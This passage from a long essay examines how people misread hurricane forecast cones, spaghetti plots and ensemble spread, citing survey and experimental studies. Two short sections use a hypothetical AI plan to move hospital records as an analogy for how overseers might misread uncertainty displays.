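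Since 2011 the official graphic has carried a note explaining that the cone shows the probable path of the storm's centre, not the storm's size or the limit of hazardous conditions. The Floridians in the 2019 survey still got these points wrong. The professionals whom Eastern Research Group surveyed rated the note highest of any feature, at 88 out of 100, although many of them also misunderstood the cone. One reason may be that people barely look at such text. Millet and colleagues tracked students' eyes and found that they spent far more time on the cone than on anything else. The banded design's explanation was the longest, but students spent the least time on it, probably because it was lower on the page.

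A viewer who can repeat the note might still not use it when judging the risk to a particular town. Boone, Gunalp and Hegarty drew this distinction in the title of their 2018 study on explaining the cone's conventions, *Explicit versus actionable knowledge*. A good test of an explanation would therefore ask people to judge the risks at several places as well as to say what the cone means.

Alberto Cairo, a specialist in data graphics who helped design Millet's alternatives, told MIT Technology Review that clearer labels could teach people what the letters and colours stand for, but that the human habit of taking pictures literally is harder to overcome. Adding information to the map has had limited success. Florida State University's *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas* describes a survey in Florida and Georgia about a cone that also showed watches and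 warnings for inland areas. It helped people find the places under a watch but not those under a warning, and it did not change how much risk they perceived or what they intended to do. Replacing the cone with moving dots can stop people from mistaking the cone's width for the storm's size, but people can misread the dots in a different way.

### Hurricane Ian

Hurricane Ian in 2022 had much in common with Charley. According to *Check out the brand-new hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty’ graphics arriving this season* (Henson, 2026), the official track pointed to a strike near Tampa Bay less than 36 hours before Ian came ashore near Fort Myers as a powerful Category 4 storm. The centre had veered towards the right-hand edge of the cone. Because Ian was so large, its storm surge (the seawater a hurricane pushes ashore) reached well beyond that edge and caused major flooding as far south as Naples.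 Ian killed at least 161 people and caused $112 billion in damage.

Henson presents Ian as an example of the containment effect. That fits Naples, which was flooded by a storm whose centre passed to the north. It fits Fort Myers less well, because the centre came ashore towards the edge of the cone but still inside it. Anyone there who felt safe because the forecast pointed at Tampa made the older mistake of watching the middle of the cone. Hiding the centre line wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because people can estimate the middle themselves and news reports name the city where forecasters expect landfall.

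Attention tends to follow the forecast track. ERG cites a 2017 study of web searches and visits to a weather site that found interest was greatest near the end of the five-day track and fell in places the track moved away from. A shrinking cone can add to this. *The Hurricane Cone of Confusion*, which uses Ian's cone of 25 September as an illustration, points out that a place can seem to move out of the cone as a storm approaches, even while the track shifts towards it.

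The 2026 Atlantic circles show how this can happen. Suppose a town is 90 nautical miles to the right of the forecast track three days before the storm arrives. The three-day circle has a radius of 95 miles, so the town is just inside the cone. Two days later the track has shifted 40 miles towards the town, but the one-day circle has a radius of only 39 miles, so the town, now 50 miles from the track, is outside the cone. If errors are equally likely in every direction and follow a bell curve, the chance that the storm's centre will pass within 50 miles of the town has risen from about 25% to about 50%. A resident who saw only the two cones would probably conclude that the danger was passing.

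It is much harder to say how much of Ian's toll to blame on the graphic. Henson gives no survey of what people in Fort Myers or Naples had looked at or why they stayed. The cone was never meant to show surge. The agency issues separate warnings for that, and officials base evacuations largely on surge risk. In an earlier study of residents of the mid-Atlantic states, 61% said they never or only occasionally used hurricane graphics when deciding whether to evacuate.

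Still, the cone is the picture most people see. During the five days in which Hurricane Irma approached Miami in 2017, the cone drew more than 70% of page views on the agency's website. Someone who looks only at the cone learns nothing about the danger from water. It is therefore reasonable to hold the cone partly responsible for leaving people uninformed, but not to attribute any particular number of deaths to it.

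A year after Ian, the meteorologist Marshall Shepherd asked in a WUSF interview (2023) whether a perfect forecast is good if people never receive it or misunderstand it. Mayfield had judged the Charley forecast by where the storm went. By Shepherd's standard, a forecaster would also have to find out what people in Punta Gorda thought the map meant.

### The 90% cone

In 2026 the National Hurricane Center began testing a different cone alongside the usual one. It uses ellipses instead of circles, and each ellipse should contain 90% of storm centres, up from two thirds for each circle.

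The ellipses come from splitting each forecast error into two parts. The along-track error is how far the storm ran ahead of or behind the forecast, and the cross-track error is how far it strayed to the left or right. Four or five days ahead, most of the error is along-track. A circle has to be as wide as it is long, so storms that merely arrive early or late make the cone wider. An ellipse can be long in the direction of travel and narrow from side to side.

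This is why the new cone can cover many more outcomes without being much wider. Most of each ellipse's extra length also lies along the track, where neighbouring ellipses already cover the map, so the outline grows mainly at the far end. Robbie Berg of the hurricane centre told Henson that going to 90% lengthens the cone more than it widens it.

The 90% refers to the whole ellipse. An ellipse drawn only out to the separate 90% limits for timing and direction would contain less than 90% of storm centres, because a storm can be within both limits and still fall outside the ellipse. If the two errors were independent and followed bell curves, that ellipse would contain about 74% of storm centres, and both axes would have to be about 30% longer to reach 90%.

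If the ellipses perform as intended, a storm's centre will be outside the ellipse for a given time in one case out of ten instead of one in three, so storms that leave the cone will surprise fewer people. The threshold also matches the agency's peak storm surge forecasts, which give a height that the water has a 10% chance of exceeding. But more people will be inside a cone year after year without being hit, and some may stop taking it seriously.

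The new cone still has a hard edge, and Henson's article includes no test of whether people read it more accurately. The change could make the containment effect less or more harmful. Fewer places just outside the cone will be hit, so the belief that they are safe will do less harm. But viewers who see storms stay inside more often may trust the edge even more, and wind and surge will still cross it. The cone also still widens with time, so people have no obvious reason to stop thinking that the storm is growing.

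Berg said that the experimental cone had been well received at conferences, and the agency is collecting comments from users. Approval from either source may not mean that people understand the cone, since in the 962 comments from 2004, people who liked a graphic often misunderstood it. A single season is also a weak test of the 90% figure, because successive forecasts for one storm tend to share the same error and so aren't independent.

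The standard cone also changed in 2026. It now permanently includes the inland watches and warnings from the Florida State study, and a single shading covers all five days. The single shading removes the dotted area, which 58% of surveyed Floridians mistook for the storm at its largest.

### A band around an AI plan's outcome

An AI system that proposes to move a hospital's patient records might show the predicted outage as a band from two to seven hours, with a central estimate of four. An overseer who reads this band as people read the cone might plan for four hours, or treat seven as the worst case. If the band covers only two thirds of outcomes, both would be mistakes. A sentence beside the band could show how often and by how much earlier outages fell outside it: "In 7 of 20 earlier transfers the outage was outside this range, and the longest lasted 31 hours."

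The band would also show only how long the outage might last. The chart would not show the permanent loss of some records, much as the cone did not show the flooding in Naples. An overseer who saw a narrow band might conclude that the whole plan was safe, even though the system had confidently predicted only the length of the outage.

People may be less likely to mistake width for size when the forecast is about an AI plan rather than a storm. Padilla and colleagues suggest using summary displays where viewers can't mistake the boundary for a physical one, and a chart of hours carries less risk of that than a map. But viewers could still read a band that widens over the weeks after a software change as a problem that is getting worse. The hurricane experiments did not test whether they would.

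## Spaghetti plots: single lines, gaps and overall shape

On a hurricane spaghetti plot, the storm is more likely to go where the lines are close together and less likely to go where they are sparse. The plot has no outer edge for people to mistake for a boundary. People read the spacing of the lines fairly well when they look at the whole plot, but less well when they look up a single place, because they give too much weight to whether a line happens to run through it.

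### Reading a crowd of lines

One argument for drawing the individual members is that people can estimate the average of a group almost at once, such as the average size of a set of circles or the average direction of a set of moving dots. Padilla and colleagues cite a study in which even four-year-olds could judge the average size of a group of objects.

The evidence is more mixed on how well people judge variety. Witt and Clegg (2021), in *Dynamic Ensemble Visualizations to Support Understanding for Uncertain Trajectories*, cite research in which people accurately saw how much a group of objects varied, but also studies in which people watched many uncertain paths and still had a poor grasp of how widely the paths could stray. They suggest that a quick visual impression of all the paths together may work better than reasoning about them.

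Individual forecast lines also show details that a summary display hides. In 2012 the official cone showed Tropical Storm Debby moving west off the Louisiana coast, while half of the model tracks headed east towards the Florida panhandle. Debby went east and came ashore north of Tampa Bay. In *Hurricane Warning*, a public guide to these charts, Bhatia uses Debby to show that a split among the lines can be a sign that the cone is less reliable than usual. Witt and Clegg give the example of Hurricane Jeanne in 2004. Forecasters correctly expected Jeanne to loop, but this turned the cone into a circle, which gave viewers no idea where the storm would go next.

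One drawback of spaghetti plots is that viewers can't tell lines apart when they are too close together, and a large ensemble can merge into a solid mass. Viewers can also read things into the lines that the forecast doesn't contain. In the oil-rig experiment described earlier, students who saw tracks lowered their estimate of the storm's strength on arrival by about 0.04 of a gauge for every 10 kilometres between the rig and the middle of the forecast, twice the rate for those who saw a cone. At 300 kilometres, that comes to a reduction of about 1.2 gauges for tracks and 0.6 for a cone. Sparse lines meant that the storm was unlikely to reach the rig, but some students apparently thought they meant it would be weaker if it did.

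### The pull of a single line

Padilla and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether individual lines mislead people. They showed 43 students a set of hurricane tracks and two oil rigs about 100 kilometres apart, and asked which rig would suffer more damage. The researchers always counted the rig nearer the middle of the forecast as the right answer. A track always ran through one of the rigs, sometimes the one nearer the middle and sometimes the one farther from it.

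Almost everyone chose correctly when the line ran through the nearer rig, but many switched their answer when it ran through the farther one. The researchers repeated the experiment with 35 other students, who could also answer that the damage would be equal.

| | Line through the nearer rig | Line through the farther rig |
|---|---|---|
| 43 students: predicted chance of choosing the nearer rig | 99.7% | 64% |
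| 43 students: trials in which they chose the farther rig | 12 of 688 | 304 of 688 |
| 35 students: predicted chance of choosing the nearer rig | 99.99% | 55% |
| 35 students: trials in which they chose the farther rig | 1 of 481 | 238 of 420 |

The predicted chances come from a statistical model and describe a typical student. The counts pool everyone's answers and make the error look worse. In the first group, students chose the nearer rig in only 56% of the trials where the line ran through the other rig.

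The figures for the second group also leave out every "equal damage" answer. With those included, there were 560 trials in which the line ran through the farther rig. Students chose the farther rig in 238 of them, equal damage in 140, and the nearer rig, which was the right answer, in only 182 (about a third).

Most of the students probably had little experience of hurricanes, and the researchers told them little about what the lines represented. The task also directed their attention to two marked points. Padilla and colleagues suspect that single lines would matter less if people had to judge a whole county. They recommend spaghetti plots for questions about areas and patterns, but a resident deciding whether to leave needs to know about one place.

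Drawing more lines might reduce this problem, since each line would stand out less. *Visual-spatial biases in ensemble cognition* (Padilla, 2018) tested this by asking 200 students to rate the likely damage to one rig on a scale from 1 to 7. Each student saw maps with 9, 17, 33 or 65 lines. Every map had two versions that differed only in the position of one line, which either ran through the rig or lay in the mirror-image position on the other side of the forecast.

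| Lines on the map | Average rating, line through the rig | Average rating, line on the other side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.55 | 2.84 | 1.71 |
| 17 | 4.27 | 2.99 | 1.28 |
| 33 | 3.98 | 2.80 | 1.18 |
| 65 | 4.24 | 2.68 | 1.56 |

Moving one of nine lines raised the rating by 1.71 points, although the rig's distance from the middle hadn't changed. The effect was smaller with 17 or 33 lines but almost as large with 65 as with nine, so adding lines does not reliably reduce it. In further experiments, Padilla asked students to explain their reasoning and gave others instructions about the display, and concluded that the error depends on what viewers know as well as what they see.

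Padilla's program kept all the other lines a small distance away from the rig, so when the movable line was on the other side, the rig sat in an empty strip. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether the line alarmed people or the gap reassured them.

### What a gap means

Neither reaction makes much sense, because the members are only a sample of what could happen. If forecasters ran the model again from slightly different starting states, the lines would fall in slightly different places. A town in a narrow gap between two tracks is in about as much danger as a town under one of them.

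An ensemble can also miss a whole type of outcome by chance. If an outcome has probability p and the ensemble has n independent members, the chance that no member contains it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an outcome with a 5% probability, that chance is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, with 20 members and about 8% with 50.

| Chance of the outcome | Missing from all of 9 members | Missing from all of 20 | Missing from all of 50 |
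|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 63% | 36% | 8% |
| 1% | 91% | 82% | 61% |

A forecaster would need 59 independent ensemble members to have a 95% chance of seeing a 5% outcome at least once, and 299 for a 1% outcome. People often most need to know about rare disasters, and a chart of 20 lines will usually omit them.

These figures are optimistic, because real members are rarely independent. If two members start from similar states and use the same formulas, when one misses an outcome, the other is more likely to miss it too. Suppose 50 members fall into ten groups of five, and the members of each group always agree. The ensemble then contains only ten independent forecasts, and the chance of missing a 5% outcome rises from 8% to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. When the outcome does appear, it appears in at least five of the 50 lines, so the risk looks like 10% or more.

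Thinning out a crowded chart can make the problem worse. If a designer picks nine of 50 lines at random, the chance that no line shows an outcome with a 5% probability rises from 8% to 63%. *Striking a Balance* (2024) describes a more careful method, in which a computer sorts the forecasts into eight clusters by where they end and draws one line from each. A lone outlier counts as its own cluster, so it stays on the chart.

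The researchers tested this and other designs on forecasts of deaths from a disease, using real COVID-19 data, in experiments with 695 and 389 people. People who saw the eight chosen lines predicted the future trend better and were less surprised by what happened. But no design was best on all 14 measures. The researchers also added the eight-line design to the first experiment seven weeks after testing the others, so that comparison is less reliable. Because the method draws one line for a cluster of 30 forecasts and one for a lone outlier, viewers can no longer judge how likely an outcome is from how many lines show it.

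### Moving dots

Another way to weaken the influence of a single line is to draw no lines. Witt and Clegg replaced the tracks with 18 small squares that moved from the storm's position to the coast in about 0.15 seconds. The distribution of their paths approximated a bell curve, and 12 of the 18 stayed within the area a cone would have covered. The students also saw ordinary cones for comparison.

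In one experiment, 15 students set the size of an evacuation zone on a coast about 800 miles long. They made it nearly 27 miles wider after watching the dots than after seeing the cone. In another, students decided whether to evacuate a single town. They evacuated towns beyond the cone's edge in 39% of trials with the dots and 8% with the cone. The second result comes from only eight students, because four of the 12 who started did not finish.

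The experiment had no correct evacuation rate, because the instructions said that both a missed hurricane and a needless evacuation would be expensive but gave no amounts. A higher rate was therefore not necessarily better. With the cone, evacuations fell abruptly around the edge, as the containment effect would predict, whereas with the dots they declined more gradually, which is closer to how the risk itself declines.

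Motion seems to explain little of the earlier difference between the dots and the cone. Witt and Clegg also compared the dots with 18 still lines on the same paths, using 39 students, and evacuation rates were nearly the same. The earlier difference probably arose because dots and lines both show ensemble members and the cone does not, although no single experiment in the paper compared all three. The researchers also did not record whether a line or dot crossed the town, so it is unclear whether dots avoid the error that Padilla found. They suggest repeating the animation with a new sample of paths each time, so that no town stays under the same track.

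Dots may also make people less cautious where the danger is greatest. In *Dynamic Ensembles versus Cones of Uncertainty*, an earlier experiment with 40 students, Witt, Clegg and colleagues found that people evacuated towns near the centre of the forecast in 72% of trials with dots, compared with 94% with cones. Evacuations fell further as the dots spread out. That drop is partly reasonable, since a storm threatens each town less when its possible paths cover more coast. But a forecaster would not want people in the most exposed towns to stay because the forecast was uncertain. In the 2021 experiment, however, students evacuated about 95% of central towns with either display.

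All these students attended a university in Colorado, where hurricanes are not a threat. In *The Impact of Familiarity on Visualizations of Spatial Uncertainty*, Witt, Clegg and colleagues therefore compared 22 Colorado students with 20 in Pensacola, Florida. People in Pensacola had seen the limits of the cone six months earlier, during Hurricane Sally. The city was inside the cone on the morning of 12 September 2020 and outside it a day later, but the storm then turned and came ashore about 30 miles away, closing the campus for ten days.

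Even so, the Florida students treated the cone's edge as the limit of danger. They evacuated 78% of the towns inside it and chose not to evacuate 79% of those outside, although they had been told that conditions could be hazardous beyond the cone. With 50 looping dots, evacuations declined gradually in both groups. The Florida students were more reluctant to evacuate with either display, perhaps because they had seen more false alarms.

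A yes-or-no decision about evacuation can't show whether people would take smaller precautions. Witt, Labe and Clegg (2022) asked about the need to prepare as well as the need to evacuate. Both perceived needs fell sharply with distance when people saw a cone. The decline was smoother with animated tracks, and people further out were much more likely to see a need to prepare.

The choice of dots still matters. Witt, Labe and colleagues (2023), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Hurricane Forecasts with Animated Risk Trajectories*, found that perceived risk changed with the density of the moving symbols and with whether they formed one cluster or two. People should respond to those features when they come from the forecast. But a designer can also change the density by drawing more symbols, which might alarm or reassure people even though the forecast is the same.

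### One outcome at a time

A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one possible outcome. Viewers judge how likely something is from how often it happens across the frames. The moving dots instead show all the sampled paths at once.

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two ways of moving its records, and each frame shows how long the outage would last with each method. If the first method has the shorter outage in 15 of 20 frames, viewers can see that its outage is usually, but not always, shorter. With two averages and error bars, they would have to work this out from how far the bars overlap, which is hard to do by eye. Hullman, Resnick and Adar reported in 2015 that people were better at judging how reliably one quantity exceeds another with hypothetical outcome plots than with error bars or violin plots, which use the width of a shape to show how likely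 each value is. *Striking a Balance* cites later studies that also found benefits for the general public.

On a hurricane map, this method would stop any one track from staying over a town. Padilla and colleagues suggest that fading tracks out over time could make each one less conspicuous, but caution that animation often does little to help people learn from diagrams. Viewers also have to watch for long enough, because someone who stops after 20 independent frames has the same 36% chance of missing a 5% outcome as someone looking at 20 lines.

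### Lines against bands

In the hurricane experiments, people mainly answered questions about places. *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could recognise the overall shape of a set of forecasts. It used temperature projections up to 2099 from 22 climate models, along with altered versions in which the forecasts were spread evenly, followed a bell curve or split into two groups. Each participant saw one of four displays: all 22 lines, nine representative lines, a 95% band around the median, or that band with a 50% band inside it.

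The analysis covered 440 people, who chose the sketch that best matched the whole set of forecasts and then the one that best matched the forecasts for 2099. People who saw 22 lines were clearly more accurate than people who saw bands in 11 of 16 comparisons, and were also more accurate in the other five, but less clearly. The largest gap, 64 percentage points, was for evenly spread forecasts. People who saw nine lines were clearly more accurate than those who saw bands in nine of the 16 comparisons. People who saw bands tended to imagine a bell curve even when the forecasts had a different shape.

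Part of this advantage may come from the test. The sketches of the whole forecast were drawings of lines, so people who had just seen lines could look for a similar picture. The sketches for 2099 showed a row of marks instead, and the advantage was weaker there. Still, lines very likely have some advantage, because a plain band cannot show that forecasts fall into two groups.

Participants also chose the realistic upper limit of warming from two points, one at or above the highest forecast and one slightly below it. In all 16 comparisons, people who saw lines were much more likely to choose the higher point. A 95% band stops short of the most extreme forecasts, and viewers seem to take the farthest visible mark as the limit of what could happen.

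That is a risky rule even for lines. If the real outcome behaves like one more independent member of the ensemble, it has a 1 in 23 chance of exceeding the highest of 22 members. With nine randomly chosen members, the chance is 1 in 10. A climate expert whom Zou and colleagues interviewed saw a similar problem with summaries, because people shown a value and a range often don't know whether the range covers every result.

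In a second experiment, the researchers varied the thickness or opacity of nine lines and analysed responses from 796 people. They made lines bolder for forecasts close to many others, and thinner or fainter for isolated ones. People recognised the overall shape about as well as before, but faint outer lines could shrink the range they considered realistic. When the faintest lines had 26% opacity and the forecasts formed two groups, people were 23 percentage points less likely to choose the higher limit.

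The evidence for this effect is limited. Only nine of 24 comparisons were clear, thickness made no consistent difference, and lines at 10% opacity had a smaller and less certain effect than those at 26%. People apparently took faintness as a sign that a forecast was less plausible. They could generally see the lines, since only 2% said that the two faintest were invisible, while 24% chose the lower limit. This could be useful if the faint forecasts are poor, but it would be dangerous if one were a sound forecast of a rare disaster.

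### When the models are not equally good

The share of lines crossing an area is a rough estimate of its risk when one model produces all the lines and forecasters have no reason to favour any of them. Counting lines can be badly misleading when they come from different models, yet the two kinds of chart can look identical.

Many hurricane charts mix models that differ greatly in quality. Bhatia explains that some lines come from simple trajectory models, which estimate the winds steering the storm but leave out how the storm interacts with the surrounding air. Over five years, their track errors were almost double those of the best model. Another line may come from a statistical model based on how past storms behaved, with no data on the present atmosphere. Some charts include a line that just extends the storm's movement over the past 12 hours. Forecasters keep these models as benchmarks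 for judging better ones, but they are identified on the chart only by abbreviations such as BAMS, CLP5 and XTRP.

Suppose a chart has 12 lines: six from full physical models, three from trajectory models and three from averages of other models. All three trajectory lines run through one town, and no other line comes near it. A resident who counts lines would put the risk at one in four, although none of the better models predicts that the storm will go there.

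The averages can also mislead. If three of the physical models take the storm to Louisiana and three take it to Florida, their average heads for the coast in between, where none of them predicts landfall. Three such averages would form a tight bundle that viewers could easily mistake for strong agreement. Averages are often accurate, and Bhatia rates them as highly as the better individual models, but they repeat evidence already on the chart.

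Removing the weak models would solve part of the problem. Designers could also use the effect that Zou and colleagues found and make those models' lines fainter. A model's poor record is a good reason to give its forecast less weight, but disagreement with the other models is a much weaker one, because the majority may share a mistake. The eastern tracks for Debby, for example, contradicted the official forecast and turned out to be right.

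### Simulated runs of an AI plan

An AI system could draw a similar chart by simulating its plan many times, though this is an analogy, since none of these experiments tested people supervising AI systems. Suppose the system simulates the hospital's database transfer 20 times and draws a line for each run, showing how many records staff can open hour by hour. If the transfer has a 5% chance of permanently losing records, more than a third of such charts would contain no run with a loss. An overseer who saw one of these could easily conclude that a loss was impossible.

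If one run did show a loss, and the lost records belonged to the overseer's own department, the overseer might react too strongly to that detail. Another 20 runs of the same plan might put the loss in a different department, just as Padilla's movable line could fall on either side of the forecast. The useful information is how often records are lost and how serious the losses are, and the department affected in a single run is weak evidence of either.

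Running more simulations would fill some of the gaps, but only for failures the simulator can produce. A simulator in which the backup always works will never show a failed backup, even in a thousand runs. Forecasts from several AI models might reveal what one simulator leaves out, unless the models were built in similar ways and leave out the same failures. Before taking reassurance from agreement among the lines, the overseer would need to know which model produced each one, how accurate that model had been on earlier transfers, and whether any of the lines were averages of the others.

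## How professional forecasters read spread and agreement

Professional forecasters also take closely bunched forecasts as a reason for confidence. Gill (2008), in *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty for Service Providers*, writes that forecasters are confident when the models are consistent, but sometimes have to issue a forecast even though the models differ greatly. Treating agreement as a reason for confidence makes sense if small spread has usually gone with small errors. Forecasters can check whether it has, and for many ensembles the relationship is poor.

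### Checking the spread

In a well-built ensemble, the real weather behaves like one more member. The average spread then nearly matches the typical error of the ensemble mean, which is the average of all the members. The error is slightly larger because the mean of a limited number of members is itself a little off. For n members, the typical error is the spread multiplied by √(1 + 1/n), so a spread of 2 degrees implies an error of 2.2 degrees with five members and 2.02 with 50.

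This relation holds only over many forecasts. If errors follow a bell curve and the spread is 2 degrees, the mean of 50 members will land within half a degree of the truth about one day in five. A forecaster who gets a good result on an uncertain day therefore learns very little about whether the spread was right.

A better check is to sort past forecasts by their spread and compare the errors in each group. Here are three imaginary large ensembles, each with equal numbers of days at each spread:

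| Spread that day (degrees) | Typical error, sound ensemble | Typical error, too little spread | Typical error, uninformative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2.6 |

The second ensemble is overconfident, but a forecaster who knew this could correct it by doubling its spread. The third ensemble's flaw is harder to detect. Its average spread roughly matches its average error, so it would pass a test of averages alone, but its spread doesn't indicate which days are risky. The hurricane cone has a similar weakness because its width is fixed.

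Forecasters can also use a rank histogram, which counts how often the real outcome fell in each position among the sorted members. Nine members create ten slots, with one below the lowest member, eight between neighbours and one above the highest. If the real weather behaves like another member, each slot should receive a tenth of the outcomes. If the spread is too small, outcomes pile up in the two end slots and the chart forms a U. The table shows the counts to expect from 1,000 forecasts if the members and outcomes follow bell curves.

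| Nine-member ensemble | Outcome below all members | Outcome between members | Outcome above all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct spread, no bias | 100 | 800 | 100 |
| Half the correct spread | 240 | 520 | 240 |
| Correct spread, but members too low by one standard deviation | 15 | 645 | 340 |

The outcome falls outside the sound ensemble's range 200 times in 1,000, so a single miss doesn't show that an ensemble is bad. Biases that change with the season can also produce a U shape. An ensemble that ran too low all winter and too high all summer, by the amount in the last row, would put about 178 outcomes in each end slot over the year. This resembles too little spread, but the remedy is to correct each season's bias rather than widen the forecast.

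Ensembles often have too little spread. Novak, Bright and Brennan (2008) wrote in *Operational Forecaster Uncertainty Needs and Future Roles* that ensembles generally had this problem, along with biases that made the forecasts less accurate. Romine, Schwartz and colleagues (2014) described insufficient spread in *Representing Forecast Error in a Convection-Permitting Ensemble System* as a persistent problem in ensembles detailed enough to simulate individual storms.

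### Members that share a mistake

An ensemble can have too little spread because every member has the same flaw. *Recommendations for Developing Useful and Usable Convection-Allowing Model Ensemble Information* (Demuth, Morss and colleagues, 2020) reports an example from a US forecaster. All winter, the models had cleared cold air away from the ground too quickly. During an ice storm that December, the forecaster's office first announced a time when the freezing rain would stop, but it continued for another 36 hours.

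Suppose an ensemble with this flaw has five members, which predict temperatures near the ground of 1.5, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.5°C. The average is 2°C and the spread is about 0.4 degrees. Every member is above freezing, so counting members gives a 0% chance of ice. But if the flaw makes each member 4 degrees too warm, the best estimate is −2°C, and rain will freeze on the roads. The error is ten times the spread, and a forecaster couldn't detect it from the five predictions alone.

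Adding members wouldn't help much. If a shared flaw shifts every member by b degrees, the typical error of the mean is √(b² + s²(1 + 1/n)), where s is the spread and n is the number of members. With a shift of 3 degrees and a spread of 1 degree, the error is 3.19 degrees with five members and 3.17 with 50, so the larger ensemble looks more impressive but is barely more accurate.

Forecasters can correct for a steady flaw they know about, but flaws come and go with the weather. Novak and colleagues point out that automatic corrections based on recent errors work worst when conditions change rapidly, which is often when dangerous weather develops.

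### Confidence in US forecast offices

Demuth's team watched more than 20 forecasters at work in 2015 and 2016, then interviewed 31 others in 12 local National Weather Service offices in 2017. The interviews lasted a median of 76 minutes. The researchers looked for themes instead of counting answers, so the interviews show how forecasters reason but not how common each habit is.

Forecasters said that several kinds of agreement raised their confidence. One grew more confident when the members of an ensemble agreed, when successive runs of the same model agreed, or when different models agreed. Another said it was a sort of ensemble when a model put a storm in the same place "run after run after run".

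Agreement between models from different centres is usually more informative than agreement between successive runs of the same model, although models from different centres can also share observations and approximations. Successive runs use newer observations, so their forecasts have remained consistent as some new data came in, but they can repeat the same model error. A model that clears cold air too quickly will do so in every run.

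The forecasters did not trust every number. One complained that "90 doesn't always mean 90". An emergency manager would call to ask about three inches of snow, pay for trucks and overtime because of a 90% forecast, and then see the figure drop to 60% the next day. Probabilities should change as new data arrive, so one such drop doesn't prove that the first figure was wrong. But the forecaster had seen many high figures drop sharply, and only checking how often the predicted event followed all the 90% forecasts could show whether this was bad luck.

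Few forecasters had such a count. They wanted one for the situations that mattered locally, such as heavy rain or snow with high winds, because a model can earn a good score over a whole season mostly from quiet days. Some tried to learn from experience what a model's 50% meant in practice. Others said they had no time to check, or that the data disappeared within a week. Several distrusted the records developers offered, and one suspected the developers of choosing three or four excellent cases.

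An exercise with nine forecasters shows that seeing an ensemble can raise forecasters' confidence even when the ensemble is flawed. In *How Do Forecasters Utilize Output from a Convection-Permitting Ensemble Forecast System?*, Evans, Van Dyke and Lericos (2015) moved data from Tropical Storm Fay, which hit Florida in 2008, to the Houston area and renamed the storm Trixie. The forecasters predicted three days of rainfall from ordinary guidance, then revised their forecasts after seeing a 16-member ensemble. The ensemble had some skill, but its spread was too small and its rainfall was biased.

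Most participants became more confident, whether the ensemble matched their first forecast or supported a higher rainfall total. Two participants rejected the ensemble because they thought it was biased or too narrow. Three others noticed the same faults but still found it useful. According to an abstract of the study, participants became more confident without any meaningful reduction in the forecast's uncertainty.

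The extra confidence may have come partly from counting the same evidence twice. Eight of the 16 members took their starting conditions from one US model and eight from another, and each member's rainfall forecast largely resembled its parent model's, with finer detail. If participants had already used those two models for their first forecast, some agreement with the ensemble was to be expected. Their revised forecasts were still more accurate on average, so the ensemble did add useful information. The study covered only one storm and nine people, too few to tell whether their confidence rose by more than it should have.

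### Favourite runs and inconvenient outliers

Forecasters can also react to spread by narrowing it themselves. In 2007 Novak and colleagues surveyed managers in US weather offices, most of them experienced forecasters, and received 237 replies to 399 invitations. Almost all said their offices used more than one source of uncertainty guidance, but some doubted that ensembles were better than a single good model or a few separate models.

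Their doubts had some basis. For more than 500 winter storms between 2004 and 2007, a simple average of two US models predicted the storm's position two days ahead better than the mean of either US ensemble. But this comparison tested only the best single forecast. An ensemble whose mean is less accurate can still give a better idea of what else might happen.

About half of the respondents who wanted forecasters to be closely involved thought forecasters should adjust the ensemble's output. Some suggested picking the most probable member. Others would remove "errant" members and recalculate the probabilities. Suppose two of 20 members predict a crippling snowstorm, and a forecaster removes both because they look unrealistic. The estimated chance falls from 10% to zero, and the remaining members agree closely. Someone who saw only the edited ensemble would mistake the forecaster's decision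 for agreement among the members.

Forecasters have a poor record of picking the best model run in advance. In a 2001 experiment on thunderstorm forecasts, teams of forecasters showed little skill in judging how good individual runs would be. There is better evidence for removing bad members when forecasting storm tracks. Forecasters at the Joint Typhoon Warning Center, a US military centre, improved their track forecasts by discarding models they judged to be in error. Novak and colleagues did not know whether discarding models would work for other weather.

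But the outlier may be the forecast that matters most. Survey respondents said high-impact weather commonly fell at the edge of the ensemble or outside it. A British study cited by Novak and colleagues also found that ECMWF's ensemble had usually given only low probabilities to severe gales, snow and flooding rain that later occurred. The ensemble wasn't necessarily faulty, because severe weather requires several unusual conditions to occur together and is hard to predict with high confidence. EUMeTrain warns in its training slides on European flood alerts that only one or a few members may capture an extreme event, and sometimes none will.

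A forecaster needs a better reason to drop an outlier than its disagreement with the other forecasts in the ensemble. For example, satellite images might contradict the storm position it started from.

### The same chart, read differently

Experts disagree about how much of an ensemble they need to see. In the 2007 survey, 62% of managers in local offices expected forecasters to look at up to 10 members when dangerous weather threatened, and another 21% said up to 20. These answers may partly reflect habit, since the offices' computers showed only 10 members of the main US ensemble. In the Trixie exercise, about half of the participants wanted only the highest, lowest and average rainfall, while the rest also wanted to know how the members were spread.

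Demuth and colleagues tested a compromise display that showed rainfall from the control, the member with the unaltered starting state, overlaid with contours of the ensemble's probabilities. Most forecasters liked it. One said that a 90% contour was already convincing, but that flipping through the members might increase confidence further. The members could show where the rain would fall and how the storm might develop, but the 90% was calculated from those same members, so looking at them adds no evidence that the figure is right.

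Others objected to the same map. One thought that putting any single member on it detracted from the purpose of an ensemble. Another didn't care which member showed what, because all were equally likely. A third could make little use of the single member without knowing how it had been altered and why that mattered.

Forecasters can also misread an average. One of the researchers' maps showed the average hour at which snow would begin across the members. A forecaster who liked it spoke of being "really confident" that snow wouldn't start before a particular hour. But if snow starts at noon, 1, 2, 3 and 4 p.m. in five members, the average is 2 p.m., and two members have snow before then. A related map showed the average time heavy snow or rain would last, but not how many members contributed to each average, so a single member could produce a number that looked definite. Forecasters also asked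 for the earliest and latest start times, which would prevent them from mistaking the average start time for the earliest.

Pappenberger and Stephens (2012), in *Visualizing probabilistic flood forecast information*, found similar disagreements among European experts who design and use probabilistic flood forecasting systems. The experts worked through a case study and reached no overall agreement on how to display the forecasts or what information should accompany them. They had sometimes resisted publishing uncertainty because they doubted that the public would understand it.

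### When the ensemble contradicts the main forecast

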